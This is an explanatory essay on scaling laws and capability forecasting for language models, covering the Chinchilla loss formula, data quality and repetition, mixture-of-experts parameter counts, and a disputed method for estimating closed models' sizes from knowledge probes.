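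The ratio between the two models' reducible losses varies less from fit to fit than the losses themselves. With the original constants, doubling both inputs divides the reducible loss by 1.23. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training on repeated text, fitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a different web dataset. It set the two exponents equal and found a value of 0.353, which gives 1.28 again.

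There are also signs that the formula itself is only approximate:

- Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve where it implies a straight line, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones.
- *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to cheaper runs and predicted more expensive ones. Its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.
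- *Skaling* (2026) compared it with an alternative in which size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. The alternative cut the error to a third when predicting larger models, but did hardly any better at the far end.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit these laws while keeping everything else the same, including the network design and the training data. Developers usually change at least one of these things between flagship models. The formula also describes dense networks, while a model with trillions of parameters may be sparse.

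### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. Under the square-root rule, with a data-quality multiplier of 1, Gopher would be √4 = 2 times as capable as Chinchilla.

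Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost all the tests even though Gopher is larger, so ranking the two by size alone would put them in the wrong order. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was ahead in 51 subjects, level in two and behind in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

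The loss formula correctly predicts that Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss, but its extra training data lowers it by more.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 0.1824 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.0403 | 0.1373 | 0.1776 |
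| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 0.1567 |

The square-root rule fails for Megatron-Turing NLG even with the token count included. The model has a higher ALScore than Chinchilla, but the loss formula ranks it lower, although that result is rough because its developers used different training text. Hoffmann and colleagues list both models on four tests of common sense. Chinchilla was ahead on three, and Megatron-Turing NLG led on the fourth by 82.0% to 81.8%. Training an oversized model on too little data improves it less than the product of its parameter and token counts suggests.

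Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable pair at their scale, and they differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla's developers used an improved optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the mix of text and the tokeniser. In a 680-million-parameter model, the optimiser and precision changes alone gave a clear improvement, so some of Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead on MMLU probably came from better methods. That does not make size alone look like a better predictor.

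### Why are the exponents close to one third?

Kaplan and Hoffmann measured their exponents but did not derive them from theory. A theory that explained the values would give us more reason to trust the laws for models larger than those tested. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes an explanation in which the reducible loss has three sources.

One source of the gain is the network's greater width, which provides more separate directions for representing features, such as concepts and grammatical patterns. A language model has to represent far more features than it has directions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which researchers call superposition. Liu and Gore argue that the resulting loss is inversely proportional to width.

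Depth matters for a different reason. They argue that most layers make similar small corrections to the same running result, so adding layers mainly averages out errors. That makes the part of the loss that depends on depth inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The remaining loss comes from unfinished training. The softmax function turns the network's final scores into probabilities. To give the correct token a probability near 1, training has to push the scores ever further apart, but the signal that drives the updates weakens as they separate. In this analysis, this part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time.

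The exponents for size, data and compute then follow in a few steps:

1. N is proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so loss that is inversely proportional to width falls as N^(−1/3).
2. If the model sees every token once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data term falls as D^(−1/3).
3. With equal exponents, the best N and D each grow as C^(1/2). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−1/6).

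The exponents in the re-fit are 0.35 for parameters, 0.37 for tokens and 0.178 for compute, compared with 0.33, 0.33 and 0.167 in the theory. Under the theoretical values, doubling both parameters and tokens divides the reducible loss by 1.26, and halving that loss takes 64 times the compute.

The derivation assumes a network with close to the best ratio of width to depth, although Liu and Gore find that a fairly wide range of shapes work almost as well. It also assumes a single pass over the data and that the three losses add up, which they expect only for large and well-trained models. They left out runs with too little training when they fitted the formula to the Chinchilla data, and they say their hypothesis needs more verification.

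The evidence supports exponents near one third but doesn't establish their exact values. Liu and Gore's formula, with its exponents fixed in advance, fits the Chinchilla runs and two other model families, Pythia and Farseer. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu let the exponents vary on about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and got 0.30 for the data exponent, with a standard error of 0.01, which puts it three standard errors below one third. Liu attributes the difference to training time being only approximately proportional to tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.37 from the same reconstructed data, so the estimate depends partly on the choice of runs and formula. Researchers had also measured these exponents before anyone derived them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

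The earlier derivation behind the argument about training time covered only a simple optimiser, but developers use more elaborate ones. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) used seven optimisers to train a single softmax layer to copy the answers of a fixed "teacher" layer. The loss followed very different paths during training, but with every optimiser the lowest loss for a given amount of data, D, fell as roughly D^(−1/3). A single layer is much simpler than a language model, and Lee and colleagues describe the origin of scaling laws as still debated.

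The main rival view is that the exponents come from the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the data exponent from two measurements of a text collection: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more preceding text, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. On this view, the exponent could differ between collections.

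Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give each side some support. They trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of linked points and found power laws even when the data contained none, as Liu and Gore would expect. But when they trained models on progressively simplified versions of natural language, the exponents changed steadily with the complexity of the text, which is hard to reconcile with fixed exponents. The argument about width also has a condition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the study behind it, reports that when superposition is weak, the loss depends strongly on how often different features occur in the data.

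This dispute matters for forecasts. If Liu and Gore are right, better data or a better network design lowers the constants A and B but leaves the exponents unchanged, so a forecaster can assume the same rate of diminishing returns for the next generation. If the exponents depend on the data, changing the training text may also change how much a model gains from the next doubling in size.

Liu does describe how performance, measured as the inverse of reducible loss, could grow as the square root of compute, as ALScore does. If researchers found designs in which layers built on one another's output instead of averaging out errors, and in which training no longer slowed as the model improved, only the loss from limited width would remain. Reducible loss would then fall as C^(−1/2). Liu presents this as the most optimistic case for future architectures and puts current models at C^(−1/6).

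## Can better data be counted as extra size?

Experiments indicate that better data can substitute for more data but can't make up for a network that is too small. The rate of substitution varies with the benchmark, the model's size and the amount of text available. The square-root rule goes further than this evidence by treating better data as interchangeable with extra size, while the loss formula has no term for how useful the training tokens are.

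### What would "twice as good" mean?

Testing a data-quality multiplier of 2 requires a way to measure it. The simplest way is to count tokens. A researcher trains a model on the new dataset, then finds how many tokens of the old dataset a model of the same size needs to reach the same loss. If the second model needs twice as many tokens as the first, the multiplier is 2.

Developers often care more about cost, so they compare the training compute that two datasets require to reach the same benchmark score. For models of equal size, compute is proportional to tokens, so this measure should agree with the token count. The two differ when the new data resembles the benchmark, because the score then rises more than expected from the fall in loss.

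A researcher can also fit the loss formula to each dataset and compare the constants, but then "twice as good" has several possible meanings:

- Halving B halves the data term. Achieving that with more tokens would take 6.7 times as many.
- Raising β makes the benefit grow with the amount of data. If B stays the same, a rise from 0.366 to 0.380 cuts the data term by 29% at 30 billion tokens and by 36% at 30 trillion.
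- E depends on how predictable the text is. A collection of near-identical legal notices would have a very low E and teach a model very little, so researchers have to test both models on the same text.

### Data quality in the loss formula

Suppose that each token of a new dataset is worth q old ones. The formula becomes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

The multiplier q appears only in the data term, so doubling it lowers that term by 22% and leaves the size term, A/N^α, unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on which term is larger. The table applies the re-fitted Chinchilla constants to one model that is short of parameters and one that is short of data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Gopher has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion.

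| Change | Reducible loss, Llama 3 8B | Reducible loss, Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0.182 |
| Data twice as good | 0.198 (down 3%) | 0.153 (down 16%) |
| Twice the parameters | 0.168 (down 18%) | 0.172 (down 6%) |
| Unlimited data quality | 0.173 (down 15%) | 0.050 (down 72%) |
| Unlimited parameters | 0.032 (down 85%) | 0.132 (down 28%) |

The square-root rule would give the same gain from doubling either parameters or data quality, in both Llama 3 8B and Gopher. In the formula, doubling the parameters of Llama 3 8B gives about five times the gain of doubling its data quality, while for Gopher it gives about a third of the gain. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as Llama 3 8B would have a reducible loss of 0.113. No dataset could bring Llama 3 8B to that level, because its size term alone is 0.173.

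These figures are rough because Meta and DeepMind used different text. They also depend on the assumption that text quality affects only the data term. Cleaner text might be easier for a small network to learn, which would lower A as well.

### What filtering experiments found

To measure the effect of data alone, researchers have to keep the network and the training procedure the same. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. The researchers fixed a training recipe for each of several scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 416 experiments with different datasets.

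Li and colleagues' best filter was a simple classifier trained to recognise text that resembles instructions with answers, or posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They kept the 10% of documents it ranked highest. When they trained the classifier on Wikipedia instead, the resulting language model's average score on 22 tasks fell from 41.0 to 35.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training text.

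The table compares models of about 7 billion parameters. DCLM-Baseline is the filtered web dataset that Li and colleagues built, and FineWeb-Edu is another filtered web dataset.

| Training data | Tokens | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU | Average of 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
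| Meta's data (Llama 2 7B) | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |

DCLM-Baseline did better than FineWeb-Edu on all three measures with half the tokens, so by these benchmarks each of its tokens was worth more than two of FineWeb-Edu's. The comparison with Llama 2 is less controlled because Meta used its own training recipe. With a seventh of Llama 2's tokens, the DCLM model scored 5 points higher on MMLU, slightly lower on the 22 tasks and clearly lower on the full set of 53. Each of its tokens was therefore worth more than seven of Llama 2's on MMLU, slightly fewer than seven on the 22 tasks and clearly fewer on the full set.

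Leaked test questions probably don't explain the MMLU result. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

They also found that the value of a data source depends on the data it is combined with. Adding a mixture of Wikipedia, books, code and similar material raised the 22-task score of a model trained on C4, a lightly filtered web dataset, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9.

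The ranking of datasets hardly changed between models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.98), but this may not hold for large models when the pool of training text is small. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large enough models, with enough training, did better on unfiltered or loosely filtered text than on strictly filtered text. The strict filter kept only about 2% of the pool, but scarcity may not fully explain the result, because the looser datasets still did better when the strictly filtered one had about ten times as many tokens.

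*InfoLaw* (2026), which fits a scaling law to mixtures of text of different quality, provides similar evidence. Its recommended mixture favours quality for small models or short training runs, and diversity for large models or long runs. The same filter could therefore have a multiplier above 1 for a small model and below 1 for a large one. This casts doubt on the square-root rule, which forecasters apply to models far larger than those in any published filtering experiment.

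### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score, Q, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Here Q is the share of training samples that are clean. The researchers corrupted the rest by replacing half of the tokens in each sample with random ones. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, at seven values of Q from 1.0 down to 0.5, and ran each combination three times. The 63 runs gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401.

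The formula from Subramanyam and colleagues implies that, in language modelling, spoiling half the samples does about as much harm as throwing half of them away. Converting quality into an equivalent number of tokens requires dividing γ by β, which gives an exponent of 1.01. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality, but they base this on γ alone, which is well below 1. In a parallel experiment on English-to-German translation, the exponent was 0.69, so a dataset with half its samples spoiled was worth 62% of a clean one.

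This is good evidence that better data can be counted as extra tokens, at least when poor quality means random noise. Under the fitted law, quality also matters less as the amount of data grows. Corrupting half the samples adds 0.31 to the loss at 100 million tokens but only 0.05 at 10 billion.

The experiment can't settle whether better data substitutes for size. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one network size for each task, so they couldn't test whether cleaner text changed the size term. Their score also has a maximum of 1, which means "no added noise", so it doesn't cover replacing ordinary web pages with better explanations.

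### Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B

Meta released two 70-billion-parameter models nine months apart, which allows an unusually clean comparison. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 2 trillion training tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3 8B* lists Meta's results for the base models, so post-training can't explain the differences in those results.

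| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.7 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
| AGIEval (admission and qualification exams) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 45.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 78.7 | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| Winogrande | 81.8 | 83.1 | 76.1 |

Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* gives Llama 3 70B an ECI of 121, compared with 106 for a Meta model released on 18 July 2023, the day Llama 2 came out. If that model is Llama 2 70B, ECI rose 15 points with no increase in parameter count.

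Size still mattered. Llama 3 8B was trained on newer data and 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2 70B, but scored lower on all four tests. The loss formula also ranks Llama 2 70B ahead, because its entire reducible loss, 0.148, is lower than Llama 3 8B's size term alone.

The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from quality, because Meta changed the amount of data and its quality together. In the formula, increasing the data from 2 to 15 trillion tokens of the same quality lowers the reducible loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 23%. Better tokens would lower it further, but the size of that effect can't be determined from benchmark scores alone. Training a third model on 2 trillion tokens of the new data would separate the two effects.

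The token counts use different units. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that the newer tokeniser fits 3.94 characters of English into a token, compared with 3.17 for the old one. At those rates, the amount of text increased about 9.3-fold, not 7.5-fold. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) lists other changes, including four times as much code, more languages and new quality classifiers.

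A forecaster could still make the square-root rule fit by assuming that data quality improved enough. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling, 15 points is a capability ratio of 8, so the rule requires a data multiplier of 64. The increase in tokens accounts for a factor of 7.5, which leaves 8.5 for quality. But this 8.5 is a remainder that nobody measured, and it includes the effects of the new tokeniser and any post-training that affected the ECI scores. Nobody could have known it before Llama 3 came out.

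### Training on the same text more than once

A developer that runs short of good text can repeat it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measures what repetition is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. From runs like these, the study derives a formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

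effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16 passes over fresh text.

Repetition therefore limits how selective a developer should be, because a stricter filter leaves less text and the model has to see it more often. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that repeating too small a part of DCLM-Baseline can do worse than a single pass over the larger, less filtered dataset it came from. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that loosening the filter is better than repeating scarce text too often. Its scaling law includes a constant for how many generic tokens one token from a target domain, such as German or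 mathematics, is worth. This constant is a measured version of the data-quality multiplier, but it applies to one domain at a time.

Four passes is not a universal limit. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German-language models kept improving well beyond four passes over a heavily filtered dataset, and stayed ahead of a model still being trained on new but unselected text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) partly explains this. In its mathematical analysis of linear regression, backed by tests on language models, the number of passes that are almost as good as fresh data depends on the dataset's size and distribution.

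*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures the value of tokens derived from text the developer already has. Their total benefit levels off as the developer adds more, and it does so sooner in larger models. A forecaster who multiplies a large size increase by a large allowance for derived tokens may therefore be counting on a benefit that shrinks as the model grows.

### Could scarce data make size matter more?

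The strongest recent argument for size comes from the research company Q Labs and applies to a developer with plenty of compute but no new text. After too many passes over the same text, a model starts to overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of that text and gets worse at predicting other text. Larger networks overfit sooner. The usual remedy is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update.

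In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies had used too little weight decay in long training runs. In their fits, doubling the network's size raises the best weight decay by 32%, and doubling the number of passes over the data raises it by 58%. They also trained ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks.

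On 100 million unique tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute raised the loss. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. Stronger weight decay alone only delayed the rise in loss for single networks, while the ensembles kept improving.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates this law to 5 trillion tokens. For that much data, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a network of 250 billion parameters. With 10²⁹ FLOP of compute, the new law gives roughly 1.75 quadrillion, about 7,000 times as many, and the number keeps rising with more compute.

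That total adds up the parameters of every network in the ensemble. In the runs on 100 million tokens, Baron and colleagues found that the best size for each network levelled off and that extra compute went into training more networks. The total may count some networks more than once. The compute budget would cover only about two passes over 5 trillion tokens with 1.75 quadrillion parameters, but Vegesna and colleagues describe several passes. The method averages snapshots of the same network from different points in training, and counting each snapshot separately would explain the discrepancy.

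The factor of 7,000 also comes from comparing answers to two different questions. The Chinchilla ratio applies when compute is fixed and text is unlimited. If text is fixed and compute is plentiful, the Chinchilla formula also predicts that a larger network will always do better, but the gain is small. On 5 trillion tokens, 7,000 times the parameters would cut the reducible loss roughly in half, whereas under the square-root rule the model would be 84 times as capable.

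Results from small models confirm that adding parameters brings low returns. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Their loss above an estimated floor falls as size to the power −0.024, so ten times the parameters removes only about 5% of that loss. An ensemble of four networks has a loss about 0.15 lower than a single network with the same total number of parameters, so how a developer arranges extra parameters can matter more than how many there are.

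The prescription also goes far beyond the evidence:

| | Range used to fit the law | Extrapolated to |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 25 to 400 million | 5 trillion |
| Parameters per network | 30 to 398 million | Not stated separately (1.75 quadrillion in total) |
| Passes over the data | Mostly 2 to 64 | Several |
| Training compute | Up to about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |

Baron and colleagues tested their recipe at up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and it held up well. The extrapolation extends to a billion times more compute than their largest test, and about 2,600 times more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

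We can't yet tell from small runs which formula to extrapolate. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fitted several formulas to the same 20 runs, including the Chinchilla formula and one that combines parameters and unique tokens in a single term. For a network of unlimited size trained on 300 million unique tokens, an amount within the range of the runs, these two predict similar losses of 2.87 and 2.92. For 5 trillion unique tokens, they predict 2.16 and 1.08.

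## How many parameters do frontier models have, and which ones count?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the parameter count is known. But developers of closed frontier models don't publish it, and a sparse model has two counts, total parameters and those active for each token, which can differ by a factor of more than 30.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Each layer of a dense transformer has two main parts. The attention part compares tokens with one another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model is a sparse model that replaces the single feed-forward network, in most or all layers, with many separate ones called experts. A small extra component, the router, chooses among them. Each token passes through such a layer in four steps:

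1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its own parameters, which gives every expert a score.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token. The rest are skipped, so they take no computation.
4. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passes the sum on. The next layer has its own router, which makes a new selection.

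The router's parameters change during training along with all the others, and this produces a division of labour among the experts without anyone assigning them subjects.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts of 10 million parameters each, its router selects 4 of them for each token, and the attention part has another 20 million parameters. The layer has 660 million total parameters, of which 60 million are active per token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of how sparse a model should be, measures sparsity as the share of experts that a token skips, which in this layer is 60 out of 64, or 94%. Others use the ratio of total to active parameters, which is 11 here.

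Training compute depends only on the active parameters, but memory depends on the total, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token. A developer can therefore add experts with little extra computation if its chips have enough memory to hold them.

### The square root of total × active

The converter that Thompson offers for sparse models uses this rule of thumb:

dense equivalent = √(total parameters × active parameters)

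DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Under the rule, it is equivalent to a dense model with √(1,600 × 49) = 280 billion parameters, the size of Gopher, trained on the same text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Thompson presents this rule as a calculator and gives no derivation or test. It is separate from the square-root rule for successive generations, although a forecaster could apply both to the same model.

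The rule is easier to assess in another form:

dense equivalent = active parameters × √(total ÷ active)

If the number of active parameters is fixed, doubling the total multiplies the dense equivalent by 1.41. An informal estimate from a forum discussion is that doubling the ratio of total to active parameters multiplies effective compute by about 1.4.

The two claims agree if both models are trained on the same number of tokens, though both are rules of thumb and could still be wrong. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²), or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 280 billion parameters would need 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text, which is 5.7 times as much. The forum estimate implies a factor of 5.4, since a ratio of 33 is about five doublings.

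The same discussion suggests that sparser models need more text per active parameter to make the best use of their compute. If so, sparsity helps less when good text is scarce, and the rule would overstate the gain for a developer who doesn't have enough of it.

### What do sparse scaling laws say?

Researchers have fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models since at least 2022. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) takes up a formula from the 2025 study of sparsity, which adds two terms to the Chinchilla formula:

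L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and S is the sparsity. The other letters are fitted constants. If 1 − S is the active share of the parameters, the rule gives a dense equivalent of N × √(1 − S) parameters.

The formula can match the rule exactly only if the size-dependent loss depends on N × √(1 − S) alone, which requires a and c to be zero and δ to be half of γ. Otherwise, one term depends only on total parameters and another only on sparsity, so two models with the same dense equivalent can have different losses even when they train on the same number of tokens. The rule can then be a fair approximation, but only over some range of sizes.

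The fitted law does support the rule's general direction. At each of five compute budgets, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found that higher sparsity raised the best total parameter count, lowered the best active count and lowered the loss. Counting only active parameters misses the benefit of the extra experts, so that count is too low for predicting loss. However, these budgets cover only arithmetic, and a real cluster also spends time moving tokens between chips that hold different experts.

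The exponent of one half has weaker support, because it rests on the informal estimate above. A different exponent would considerably change the dense equivalent of a very sparse model. With an exponent of one third, the dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be 157 billion parameters.

### What outsiders know

Parameter counts are most reliable for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and count them. Musk's figures for Grok are weaker evidence. He is in a position to know the sizes, but he has a product to promote and outsiders can't check what he says. An executive who states the size of a rival's model also has a product to promote but lacks inside knowledge, so their figure deserves little more weight than a rumour.

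For most closed models, outsiders have to infer the size. One method estimates it from the model's price and speed, using assumptions about the hardware that runs it. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that these estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of two, because developers may store parameters in fewer bits, process many requests together and set their own profit margins. Li proposes asking models about obscure facts instead.

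He reasons that a model can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem but not the date a small town in Maine was founded. It has to store that date in its parameters, which have limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that capacity at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 250 gigabytes of facts. A model that contains more facts than a small network could store must be larger.

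The limit is approximate. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who checked Li's work, note that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models, and that a later study using a different method found 3.6.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes naming the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes naming the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. Some questions came from a language model and some from Li, but most of the hard ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or were about the work of little-known computer scientists.

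He sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. He dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

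In the version of April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. A model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the number of parameters in billions. Size accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, he solved the equation for N:

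N = 10^((score − 0.132) ÷ 0.147)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this gave about 9.7 trillion parameters, which corresponds to a score of about 0.72.

Small errors in a model's score cause large errors in its estimated size. Doubling a model's size raises its predicted score by only 4.4 percentage points, so an error of 4.4 points in the score doubles or halves the estimate, and an error of 15 points changes it tenfold. GPT-5.5's estimated size is also far outside the calibration range, at six times that of the largest model whose parameters Li could count.

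### Why the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and published the results on LessWrong as *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the code replaced every negative tier score with zero, although Li's paper stated that tier scores could fall below zero. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers. For a question about which country contains Cape Simpson, the listed answer is "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. After correcting both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters.

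Most of the change came from the code. Small models guess more often than large ones on questions they can't answer correctly, so the penalty pushes their scores on hard questions far below zero. Replacing those scores with zero hides the penalty. Benjamin and Lawrence report that removing the floor at zero lowered the average for models with fewer than a billion parameters from about 0.05 to −0.39, but lowered the average for models above 500 billion parameters only from 0.57 to 0.51.

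Removing the floor therefore makes the fitted line steeper. A tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 points with the floor and about 28 points without it. If a closed model scores 10 points above the line's value for the largest open model, its estimated size is 4.8 times the open model's when the floor is included, but only 2.3 times when it is removed.

In a reply below the post, Li reported rerunning the estimate himself. With the paper's own settings, he got 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, not 9.7 trillion. Removing the floor alone lowered that to 1.9 trillion. He then revised the paper in July 2026, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 faulty questions. Removing the questions changed the estimates for individual frontier models by less than 5%.

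| Analysis | Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's paper, April | 1 point | Yes | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1 point | No | 1.5 trillion |
| Li's reply | 1 point | Yes | 8.8 trillion |
| Li's reply | 1 point | No | 1.9 trillion |
| Li's reply | None | No effect | 7.6 trillion |
| Li's reply, fitted to sparse models only | None | No effect | 10.4 trillion |
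| Li's revision, July | 1 point | Yes | 4.9 trillion |
| Li's revision, July | 1 point | No | 1.5 trillion |
| Li's revision, July | None | No effect | 4.7 trillion |

Scoring choices don't explain all the differences between the estimates in the table. Without a penalty, the estimate was 7.6 trillion parameters in Li's reply and 4.7 trillion in the revision, so the data or the calibration must also have changed.

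1.5 trillion may not be the better answer. One reader of the post objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that removing the floor makes the method worse at predicting known sizes. The second objection has support, since size accounts for 82% of the variation without the floor, down from 92%. Benjamin and Lawrence themselves say that 1.5 trillion should not be read as a confident estimate, and they take it as evidence that the method is unreliable. Li agreed in his reply that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of a closed model.

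Lines that fit the open models about equally well can give very different estimates when extended beyond them. In the July revision, Li tried a range of penalties with the floor in place. Size accounted for between 91% and 94% of the variation every time, but the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 7.3 to 34.5 trillion parameters. That model is an extreme case because Li had used it to sort the questions, which inflates its score.

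The revision's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li warns that even this may be too narrow, because only a couple of the calibration models have at least a trillion parameters.

### Errors on models of known size

Li also checked the revised method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two, but some misses were much larger. The method put Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

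The size estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro depended heavily on one setting. With reasoning turned off, the model scored so badly that the method put it at roughly a tenth of its true size. Turning reasoning on raised its score by 17.3 points, which multiplied the estimate by 12 and brought it close to the true size. Across 30 such comparisons, the average gain was only 2.3 points, so an outsider couldn't correct for the effect without already knowing the model.

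Refusals cause a different error because, without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, with reasoning turned off, fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. He attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. Penalising wrong answers helps cautious models, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty the researcher picks.

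The estimates are more consistent where caution changes little. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro use the same underlying network, and the method estimates that they have 4.7 and 5.3 trillion parameters. Musk's figure of 3 trillion for Grok 4 is within Li's interval of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, but that interval is wide enough to include most plausible claims.

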